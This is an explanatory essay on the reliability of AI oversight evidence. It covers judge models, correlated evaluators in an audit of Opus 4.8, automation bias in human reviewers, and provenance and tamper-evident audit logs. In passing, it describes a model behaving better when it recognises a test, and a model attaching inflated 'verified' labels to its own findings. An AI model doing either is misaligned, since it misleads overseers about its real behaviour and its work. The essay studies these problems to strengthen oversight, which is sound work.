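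Small human samples can also help rank models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference with people's labels on 5% of the items. The resulting rankings correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and at 0.79 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals reaching down to about 0.45.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled sample represents the material in question. Lee and colleagues show that it gives wrong estimates if the behaviour's frequency differs between the labelled set and the new material. The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work in that case, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the labelled set. It assumes that those rates are the same on the new material. If they are, a developer can measure them once and reuse the result.

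Fiedler shows that if a judge assesses one model more accurately than another, applying the same error rates to both biases the comparison, and dividing by a small J magnifies the bias. In his biology test, using the same error rates put the weaker model ahead, and the interval excluded the true value. In simulations where the judge was poor and its accuracy differed greatly between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

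This problem comes up constantly in AI oversight because developers use judges on new models, whose transcripts may differ from any that people have used to check the judge. It is safer to have people label a fresh random sample of each new model's transcripts, and PPI++ makes the best use of that sample. Both methods still assume that the human labels are correct.

### Several judges from one family

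Another way to gain confidence is to ask several judges. If three judges each miss 20% of real cases and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given case only 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same 20%, the extra judges catch nothing new, and their agreement is easily mistaken for confirmation.

If a developer averages the scores of k judges whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, the average is as precise as that of k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.8, three judges are equivalent to 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred to only 1.25.

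Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Opus 4.8 depends on several closely related models. In about 2,600 sessions, an investigator model tries to get Opus 4.8 to misbehave. The investigator writes the system prompt, plays the user, simulates tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic used two investigators, Claude Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.7 with the training to refuse harmful requests removed. Each worked through about 1,300 scenarios, most of them written by people. The audit then scored Opus 4.8 on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving users and cooperating with misuse.

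It is unclear which model did the scoring. The main text mentions "a separate judge model" without naming it, but according to the captions under the results, both investigators scored each investigation. If the captions are right, Mythos Preview helped score a comparison of Opus 4.8, itself and other Claude models. Most outsiders also could not rerun the audit, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

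Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, and that switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models. Critics object that the evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate. Opus 4.7, for example, also summarised the training transcripts and scored a separate test of whether Opus 4.8 follows its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Related models may overlook the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

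Anthropic checked whether its judges favour Claude. It showed them transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user, and asked for a safety score out of ten. It told the judge either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another AI had. A single smaller model had actually produced them all. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference for transcripts attributed to Claude. Opus 4.7 scored them up to 0.4 points higher, a small but statistically significant bias.

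This is a well-designed test of favouritism towards a name, but it does not test for shared blind spots, because only the name changed. In discussing the constitution test, Anthropic acknowledges the wider problem that a model may score well only because it reasons like its grader. It doubts that Opus 4.7's biases explain much of Opus 4.8's strong result, and cites the favouritism test as support.

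That citation does not settle the matter. All four models in the constitution test were Claude models, so a general preference for Claude would raise all their scores without changing their ranking. Shared reasoning could change the ranking, and the test of favouritism cannot detect it. However, Opus 4.8 matched or beat Opus 4.7 on all 15 dimensions, which is some evidence that the judge did not mainly reward transcripts that resembled its own.

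Weaknesses shared by related models do not explain every failure of judgment. Gemma 4 was much worse at judging biology answers from its relative Gemma 3 than those from Qwen 2.5. But Fiedler found nearly as large a gap when the judge was Mistral Large, which comes from a different developer, so Gemma 3's wrong answers may have been harder to spot.

The best evidence against a family bias in the audit comes from outside Anthropic. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute ran Petri, an open-source audit of the same kind, on models from several developers. The investigators were Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the judges were those two models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than any other publicly available model on nearly all six measures. Petri used only 346 scenarios and no real tools, and the published scores average the three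 judges. Separate scores would have shown readers where the judges disagreed, particularly where only the Claude judge was lenient.

Even a panel of independent judges would have to rely on the same transcripts. Opus 4.8 could easily distinguish Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones. If it behaved better because it recognised a test, every judge would correctly report good behaviour, and the audit would still mislead readers about how Opus 4.8 behaves in ordinary use.

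### What the label has to carry

"Model judgment" is therefore too vague by itself, because a reader needs enough detail to work out how wrong the verdicts could be. The table applies this standard to the audit of Opus 4.8.

| What the label should record | Why readers need it | What Anthropic published for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model and exact version | Error rates may change between versions | An unnamed separate judge, or both investigators |
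| Prompt, material shown and cut-off | Each can change the verdict | A short definition of each measure, scored up to 10 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human labels behind them | Readers need them to correct a rate and to see how uncertain it is | Neither |
| Population on which people measured those error rates | The rates may not hold elsewhere | None for the judge |
| Relationship between the judge and the model it judged | Related models may share blind spots | Both investigators named, and both were Claude models |

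Anthropic gives 95% confidence intervals for the audit scores. Running more sessions would narrow the intervals, but it would not correct the error if the judge is too lenient in every session.

A model's version matters even when its name stays the same. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues chose a downloadable model to split reviews into claims, partly because a company can update or withdraw a model it hosts. After either change, nobody could reproduce the original verdicts or measure their error rates.

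For the worked example above, a useful label might be: "Model judgment by Opus 4.7, prompt version 3, full transcripts. Flagged 40 of 50 known cases and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. Checked on coding transcripts from the previous model." A reader can calculate from this that the true rate is probably below about 1% and may be zero. Because the judge was checked on the previous model's transcripts, the reader also knows that the new model's might be harder to judge, in which case nobody knows the error rates yet.

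## What a human review establishes

Every method of correcting a judge model's errors depends on labels from people, so it matters how those people decided on their labels. "Reviewed by a person" can describe several different kinds of review.

| What the person does | What this can detect | What this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the original material without seeing the model's verdict | Disagreements with the model, including cases it overlooked | Mistakes that people and the model both make |
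| Judges the material after seeing the model's verdict | Clear mistakes | Plausible mistakes |
| Checks a sample of verdicts | How often the model errs, if the sample is random and large enough | Rare errors, and errors in any item outside the sample |
| Signs off a summary | Contradictions and implausible statements | Whatever the summary leaves out or misreports |

A reviewer can combine these acts. A spot-check, for example, may be blind or not.

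A human reviewer can still catch many errors when they know the underlying facts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot because the clinician had to notice that something was absent. Clinicians can check a note against their memory of the consultation, but an official who signs off a summary of several hundred thousand transcripts has no such memory to check it against.

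### Ten labels per step in DOCKET

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on rules proposed by US federal agencies and the agencies' responses. Because their dataset holds 42.3 million comments, they used models to split the comments into individual points, match the points to passages in the rules, and classify them, so every label came from a model.

One of the researchers then checked some labels by hand. For each of eleven steps, the researcher took ten items, spread across the labels the model had assigned, and looked at what the model had seen together with its label. Two steps got only seven items because the researcher stopped early. The researcher could not decide two of the 104 items, and accepted the model's label on 97 of the other 102, or 95%. Nine other steps had not yet had this check, including those that record which side a commenter took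 and what the commenter asked for.

The main text describes the same exercise as "human annotators validated 50 labels from each of eleven pipeline steps". A reader who skips the appendix would think that several people checked 550 labels.

Checking ten items reveals very little about how often a model errs at one step. If the model mislabels a share e of the items, the chance that ten randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − e)^10. This chance is 2.5% when e is 31%, so a perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any error rate from zero to 31%.

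| Labels accepted | Number of steps | Error rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 4 | 0% to 31% |
| 9 of 10 | 3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 3% to 56% |
| 8 of 8, with two undecided | 1 | 0% to 37% |
| 7 of 7 | 2 | 0% to 41% |

With 50 labels and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 7%. Pooling all eleven steps gives a range of about 2% to 11%, but that is an average over different tasks, and one step could be much worse. These ranges also assume random samples, but the checker spread the items across labels, so rare labels counted for more than they do in the full dataset.

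One of the four perfect scores was for pairing each proposed provision with its final version. In a separate audit of that step, a second round of model review led the researchers to relabel about 20% of the pairs. The hand check may have used the corrected labels. But even with a 20% error rate, a sample of ten pairs would contain no errors about one time in nine.

### Why a blind check is stronger

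The appendix to *DOCKET* describes the review as "a verification check, not a blind re-annotation". In a verification check, the reviewer sees the model's label and decides whether it is acceptable, so if two labels are defensible, the reviewer will tend to accept whichever one the model chose. A blind reviewer has to pick a label without seeing the model's, and will sometimes pick the other one. Some of those disagreements reflect real ambiguity rather than a model's mistake, but readers need to know about the ambiguity too.

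Spangher and colleagues also ran two blind checks. One covered a judge model that decided whether two points were the same, related, different or opposed. The judge had scored seven out of seven with its labels visible, and agreement was 87% on 52 pairs with the labels hidden. These results are consistent, since a judge that is right 87% of the time will get seven out of seven in more than a third of such samples, but the blind check was much more informative.

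The other blind check covered a model's judgments of whether an agency had copied a commenter's wording into the final rule. The annotator confirmed 80% of the 51 cases that the model had marked as copied. The researchers had mixed in 19 cases that the model had labelled otherwise, and the annotator found copied wording in most of those too. The model's labels therefore probably did not overstate how often agencies copy commenters, but they were unreliable for any single case. Checking only the 51 positive cases would not have revealed the copying that the model missed.

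Labels that people made for another purpose exposed the worst failure. In a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, the Federal Communications Commission cited individual comments that it was answering, which gave the researchers a set of known matches. On 274 test cases, the judge model agreed with the human labels only 67% of the time. It repeatedly marked comments as unanswered when the agency had responded by disagreeing with them. New instructions raised agreement to 96%, though this is probably a little optimistic because the researchers measured it on the same cases. A reviewer who saw such a comment marked "not addressed" might well have accepted that verdict.

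### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured its effect on labels. They asked 410 crowd workers which themes applied to excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of the workers GPT-4's suggestions.

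In the main experiment, each excerpt went to five workers, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The workers' labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, even if workers were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI. Workers with suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

Comparing a model's labels with those of people who have seen its suggestions makes the model look much better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 labels with two sets of human labels. GPT-4's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also raised the number of excerpts assigned to one theme, basing decisions on data, from four to 19. The task was subjective, and some suggestions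 may have reminded workers of themes they had overlooked, so not all of the change is error.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. Reviewers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI did better, and a bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference.

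Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's figure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation bias from that of the task's difficulty. The 31% is worrying for oversight either way, because deciding whether a model was gaming its grader is much more like applying a reporting rule than like spotting a wrong digit.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of such training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT,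 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. However, the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, which may have raised its scores and accounted for part of the gap.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw the answer and sources from an AI tool called CORA and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random,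 so the second group of questions may have been harder. A judge model that quotes a transcript to support its verdict may have the same effect on a reviewer, and a model arguing in a debate may have it on a human judge.

### Experts at their own work

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among the nine, the studies that also tested experts this way found much less bias than the rest, many of which used crowd workers with no stake in the result.

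In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were less accurate with AI in only 0.6% of observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in physicians' notes that they had adopted the model's text.

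A low rate of harm can mean that the model was rarely wrong. In the lung trial, it was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases, and the pathologists clearly adopted its error in 12 observations, which suggests they followed about one wrong prediction in ten. Experts do not always resist a model's errors this well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI had suggested the wrong category.

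The simplest remedy is to have people reach their own verdict before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own, and the model then found examples they had missed. A pipeline that stores both verdicts preserves the independent human judgment and still benefits from the model.

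Warnings also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 points higher. Three other models produced the ratings, so the physicians were relying on model judgment to decide when to distrust ChatGPT.

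### Paid annotators who use models themselves

A human reviewer can also use a model without telling anyone. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used models to summarise abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 35% in a similar test on Prolific, a platform for research studies. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for models, so workers probably used models more for these tasks than they would for most others.

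Suspected model use among survey respondents can vary greatly by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025 and recorded signs of model use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of respondents on Prolific of using a model, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

All of these figures rest on indirect signs. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) instead matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1% of submissions were assisted. That share showed no detectable increase over time, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

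This is the best evidence so far, and it is fairly reassuring about Prolific, but it does not cover Mechanical Turk or the contractors who label data for AI developers. Sehgal and colleagues could not see conversations with other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. That pushes the estimate down, while choosing only weekly ChatGPT users pushes it up. A model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided which conversations counted as assistance, so this estimate of how often a human label hides a model's judgment also depends on a model's judgment. The model's agreement with human annotators on 100 submissions was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa.

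Researchers rarely catch workers who use AI. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions banned AI. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats annotators normally use to label transcripts. A few workers account for most of the AI use, so the average rate is a poor guide for a developer who relies on a handful of annotators. If one of them is a heavy user, a large share of the "human" labels may come from a model.

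### Whether people outrank models

Human review is often not the best of the three methods, and model judgment can be better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which physicians with a model did better than physicians without one, but not reliably better than the model alone.

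The label "human" also covers people of very different reliability. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models, human annotators and 165 crowd workers on labelling tasks from published papers. Models agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers.

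People do better on other tasks. The two annotators who traced numbers in AI-written papers agreed with each other far more closely than Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with them, and only human labels revealed the failure of the *DOCKET* judge. On what people value or find offensive, human opinion is the standard, and a model can only predict it. Models, too, can be swayed by suggestion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change a judge model's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence.

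The less accurate judge may still be worth having. Chanda and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate how often CORA and the unaided physicians were right on the same 736 decisions.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right in 87.5% of cases and the physicians in 70.8%. But before seeing CORA's answer, the physicians were right in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong. After seeing it, they kept the right answer in only 31 of those 48. An overseer who had kept a record of both CORA's answers and the physicians' initial answers could have investigated the disagreements.

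No fixed ranking of the three methods fits all this evidence. Where code can't settle the question, whether a person or a model judges better depends on the task, the person, the model, and whether the second judge worked independently of the first. A rule that always ranked human review above model judgment would rank CORA's answers higher once a physician had reviewed them, although the reviewed answers were right 82.6% of the time and CORA's own answers 87.5%.

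## Recording how each claim was established

Chanda and colleagues could compare CORA with unaided physicians only because they had kept the physicians' first answers. Similarly, someone can check a method label later only if the records include the material behind the verdict and the details of the step that produced it.

| Label | What the pipeline has to record | How someone can check it later |
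|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | The exact input, the program and its version, the output | Rerun the program and expect the same output |
| Model judgment | The exact material shown, the prompt, the model version and settings, the full reply | Rerun the judge several times, or have people label the same material |
| Human review | The reviewer, what they opened and when, whether they saw a model's verdict first, their own verdict | Ask the reviewer, or give the same material to someone else |

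An engineer on the team can usually open everything in the middle column. An outside auditor can use only what the developer agrees to share, and the public normally sees just the published label. The record therefore has to be useful to people who were not there when the step ran and may not trust the people who ran it.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a widely used format for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes provenance using three types of thing, linked by named relations. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a transcript, a prompt or a claim. An activity, such as running a judge model, happens over a period of time. An agent is a person, an organisation or running software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

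| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used` | An activity began to use an entity |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came from another, for example by transformation or updating |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity, possibly following a plan |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent bears responsibility for an entity |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent worked for another, which keeps some of the responsibility |
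| `wasInformedBy` | One activity used something that another activity produced |

The invented record below covers a judge model's verdict on one transcript and a person's later review of that verdict. The prefix `ex:` marks names that the pipeline's developer chose, and a dash marks an item left blank.

```
entity(ex:transcript417, [ ex:sha256="9f2c..." ])
entity(ex:prompt3, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
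agent(ex:judge, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent',
                  ex:model="Claude Opus 4.7" ])
activity(ex:run51, 2026-03-02T14:02:10, 2026-03-02T14:02:31)
entity(ex:claim88, [ ex:text="The model speculated about its grader",
                     ex:method="model judgment" ])
used(ex:run51, ex:transcript417)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run51, ex:judge, ex:prompt3)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:claim88, ex:run51)
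wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim88, ex:transcript417)

agent(ex:reviewer12, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
activity(ex:review9, 2026-03-04T09:15:00, 2026-03-04T09:21:00)
entity(ex:claim89, [ ex:text="Claim 88 is correct",
                     ex:method="human review" ])
used(ex:review9, ex:transcript417)
used(ex:review9, ex:claim88)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:review9, ex:reviewer12, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:claim89, ex:review9)
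```

PROV has no field for the method label, but it lets developers define their own. The links are more informative than the label. The line `used(ex:review9, ex:claim88)` shows that the reviewer had the judge's verdict during the review, so the review was not blind. If the record had no line linking the review to the transcript, a reader would know that the reviewer had approved the verdict without opening the transcript. The record can't show how carefully the reviewer read the transcript, although six minutes would be suspiciously short for a very long one.

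The `wasDerivedFrom` line is less certain than the others. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while producing the painting, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a judge can receive a transcript and reach its verdict without taking account of the decisive passage. PROV does not specify how to determine whether a derivation took place, so the `wasDerivedFrom` line is a claim that could be wrong.

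W3C also provides a way to group lines of a record into a named bundle and state who or what wrote it and when. Two parties can then give different accounts of the same claim, and readers can see who gave each one.

### Adding AI models to the record

PROV classes both a unit test and a judge model as software agents, so the agent's type does not distinguish a deterministic check from a model's judgment. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to cover AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. It records each tool use and each model call as a separate activity, and links each model call to the prompt, the response and a description of the model that includes its name, provider and settings.

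A pipeline could work out most method labels from these links. If a person carried out the activity that produced a claim, the label is "human review". If the activity used a model call, the label is "model judgment". If neither applies and the program is deterministic, the label is "deterministic check".

Flowcept, an open-source tool, records a step if a programmer adds one line above the function that performs it. Each time the function runs, Flowcept saves its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response. But if a function calls a model without the wrapper, the record won't show the model call, and the verdict will look as though ordinary code produced it.

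Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that mimics one under development for 3D-printing metal parts. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings and a program scores them. GPT-4o then chooses one, and its choice influences the decision about the next layer. A user can trace a surprising choice back to the prompt and response behind it, or forward to the later decisions it affected. In an oversight pipeline, the same forward search would find every conclusion that relied on a judge model that later proved faulty.

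The demonstration shows that these searches are possible, but it did not measure how complete the records were. The first version stored only each AI agent's name and identifier, although the format can also record the versions of the agent's models and tools.

### Why software should write the label

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on tracing what AI agents do. They sort the links in a record by origin:

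| Origin | Who or what supplied the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software that ran the step | This run used transcript 417 |
| Inferred | A model or a person, afterwards | This passage supports that claim |
| Declared | The AI agent, describing its own work | A citation in the agent's answer |

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or rely on one it never mentions. A model's written reasoning has the same weakness, because it may not reflect the computation that led to the answer.

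Software should assign method labels by logging which program, model or person handled each step as it happens, which requires no interpretation. If a model instead adds the labels while writing up the findings, each label is itself a model's judgment about how the claim was established. The model might write "verified" beside a figure that a judge model had only estimated. If training rewards reports that look well supported, it also pushes the model toward the strongest label available.

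To judge whether evidence supports a claim, someone has to read both. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes an early system that splits an AI system's answer into single claims and links each one to evidence or marks it as unsupported. The system marked as supported 87.4% of 23,093 claims from a financial advice workflow and 69.6% of 3,082 claims from answers to general-knowledge questions. A language model assigned these labels, and Saxena and colleagues have not yet calibrated them against human reviewers. Both percentages should therefore be labeled "model judgment", however well the system documents its steps. The system also checks the value, unit and scale of claims containing numbers. Separate figures for those claims would help readers see how much of the 87.4% rests on these stricter checks.

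Nobody has tested a full record of this kind. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 entries for benchmarks and datasets, and none covers the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memory and intermediate claims, to final answers, their effects and any repairs. Existing benchmarks label one kind of link at a time, such as whether a source supports a claim. Wang and colleagues followed citations from 15 starting works and rated the benchmarks without an independent second coder, so they may have missed or misjudged some.

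To fill the gap, developers would need to publish runs that others can replay, with the correct links marked. More benchmarks of the current kind would not be enough. Even with such runs, experts may disagree about which links are correct, such as whether a verdict depended on a passage that the judge saw but did not need. Researchers could find out what a recording system misses by running it beside test software that logs everything and comparing the two records. Method labels should be easier to test than most links, because there is usually one right answer about what ran.

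### A ledger that reveals changes

Even a complete record is of little use to an auditor if the developer can edit it without detection. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed did not show any protection against such edits.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological ledger that makes tampering evident. The ledger covers a model's life from the choice of training data to incidents after release. Each entry has a time, an event type, the person or system responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Software writes the technical entries.

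People write entries for their own decisions. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry includes the person's reasons, the scope of the decision and the supporting documents. In an oversight pipeline, these entries would show which findings an official relied on when approving a release.

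The protection comes from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same one is practically impossible. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the first three entries, their hashes are:

h₁ = SHA-256(e₁, "GENESIS")

h₂ = SHA-256(e₂, h₁)

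h₃ = SHA-256(e₃, h₂)

"GENESIS" is a fixed starting value. Suppose the second entry records that a judge flagged a transcript, and someone later changes "flagged" to "not flagged". A verification program recomputes h₂ and finds that it does not match the stored value. If the person also replaced the stored h₂, the mismatch appears at the third entry, whose stored hash was computed from the original h₂.

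Someone who controls the whole file can still defeat this by recomputing every hash from the altered entry onwards. They could also delete the last hundred entries, leaving a shorter but valid chain. To prevent both, the developer can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service. Ojewale and colleagues include this as an option, along with cryptographic signatures that show who wrote each entry.

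None of this shows that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, because the program computes the hash from whatever text it receives. If a judge model wrongly flagged a transcript, or an employee entered "human review" for a verdict that only a model had given, the chain would preserve the error. Wang and colleagues make the same point about stronger forms of protection, which can prove that nobody altered a link but not that the link is correct.

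The chain does prevent people from rewriting the record once they know the results. For example, a developer could record the cut-off for a judge's scores before running the judge. If the hash were deposited elsewhere, an auditor could then confirm that nobody had moved the cut-off to get a better result.

### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

Biologists have labelled claims by method for many years. The Gene Ontology is a shared database of what genes do. Each entry, called an annotation, makes one statement about one gene, such as where in the cell its product is active. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* requires a code with every annotation to indicate what supports it, and groups the codes into six categories:

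| Category | What supports the annotation |
|---|---|
| Experimental | An experiment in the cited paper, including high-throughput experiments on many genes at once |
| Phylogenetic | A model of how related genes gained and lost functions during evolution |
| Computational | Computer analysis of the gene's sequence or other data, with varying input from curators |
| Author statement | A statement by the authors of the cited paper |
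| Curator statement | A judgment by one of the database's expert curators that fits no other code |
| Electronic (code IEA) | An automatic method, with no manual review of the annotation |

Most annotations belong to the last category. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* reported in 2012 that more than 98% were made by computer without a curator's oversight. EMBL-EBI's *About GOA* puts the share at more than 99% for GOA, a large collection of annotations for the proteins in the UniProt database.

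The mix of evidence varies between collections. In *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) count about 108,000 annotations for non-coding RNAs, which are gene products that do not encode proteins. About 12% of these rest on direct experiments, 5% on other evidence that a person reviewed, and 83% on computation. Across all gene products, 1,135,364 annotations had experimental support as of July 2025.

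An overall percentage would depend heavily on which genes the database includes. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 8.9 million annotations covering 5,557 species. Its release notice from three months later, *Important* (2026), lists 14.7 million annotations covering only 171 species. A developer who reports that people reviewed 30% of its claims should also say which claims it counted.

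The codes also don't rank annotations by reliability. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* recommends considering the type of experiment and the level of review as well as whether an annotation is experimental, though many users assume that experimental annotations are the most reliable. An annotation from a high-throughput experiment isn't individually reviewed by the researchers who published it or by a curator, whereas experts individually review each phylogenetic annotation twice. An oversight record should therefore have one field for the method that produced a claim and another for any later review of that particular claim.

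The Gene Ontology makes this distinction when it extends phylogenetic annotations to new species. An annotation gets a phylogenetic code if curators have reviewed it, but the electronic code if the program TreeGrafter applied the same evolutionary models to another genome without that review. A reference number identifies the automatic method, so users can find every annotation it produced. EMBL-EBI requires such a reference for all electronic annotations, along with details of each one's source.

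Because the codes have a fixed format, software can enforce rules about them. *Standardized description of scientific evidence using the Evidence Ontology (ECO)* gives several examples. If a curator infers a protein's function from its similarity to another protein, the entry must identify the other protein. Software can also check that a chain of inferences starts from an experiment and not just another prediction, which helps keep errors from spreading through sequence databases. An oversight pipeline could similarly reject a "human review" label if the record did not show what the reviewer had opened.

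Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology currently leaves out gene functions predicted by the newest AI methods because the predictions are not precise enough. Labelling them "AI prediction" would be accurate, but it would not make them good enough to include. In an earlier trial, language models wrote some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed.

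### Storage, effort and privacy

These records need little storage. The example above is about a kilobyte, so two records for each of 300,000 transcripts would take up roughly 600 megabytes. The transcripts themselves would take up about 120 gigabytes at 400 kilobytes each, but nobody could rerun the judge without them.

Searching the records is harder. Ojewale and colleagues expect a system in continuous use to produce millions of them, and call for tools to summarise them and pick out anomalies. Flowcept already lets users ask questions about its records in ordinary language through an AI agent. An auditor who accepts the agent's answer without running the search directly is relying on another model judgment, which should be labelled separately.

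Checking the evidence for every claim takes much longer than logging a step. In the test of ProvenanceTrace on general-knowledge questions, the average run took 161 seconds and produced about four claims, and most of that time went on checking them. The financial runs averaged 85 seconds, most of which went on the AI agents' own work.

People's decisions take the most effort to record, because software cannot supply their reasons. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program that asks the person for the reasons for the decision and its scope, though a busy reviewer can still type something meaningless.

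Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Transcripts may contain personal information, confidential documents and passwords, and a detailed log copies them to another place that needs protection. Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries in the ledger and keeping the full text under stricter controls. A developer could then publish a transcript's hash without revealing its contents, and an auditor who later received the transcript could confirm that it matches. But if the developer deletes the transcript to protect a user, the hash remains and nobody can check the verdict. Wang and colleagues describe this as a conflict between keeping as little data as possible and letting others verify it.

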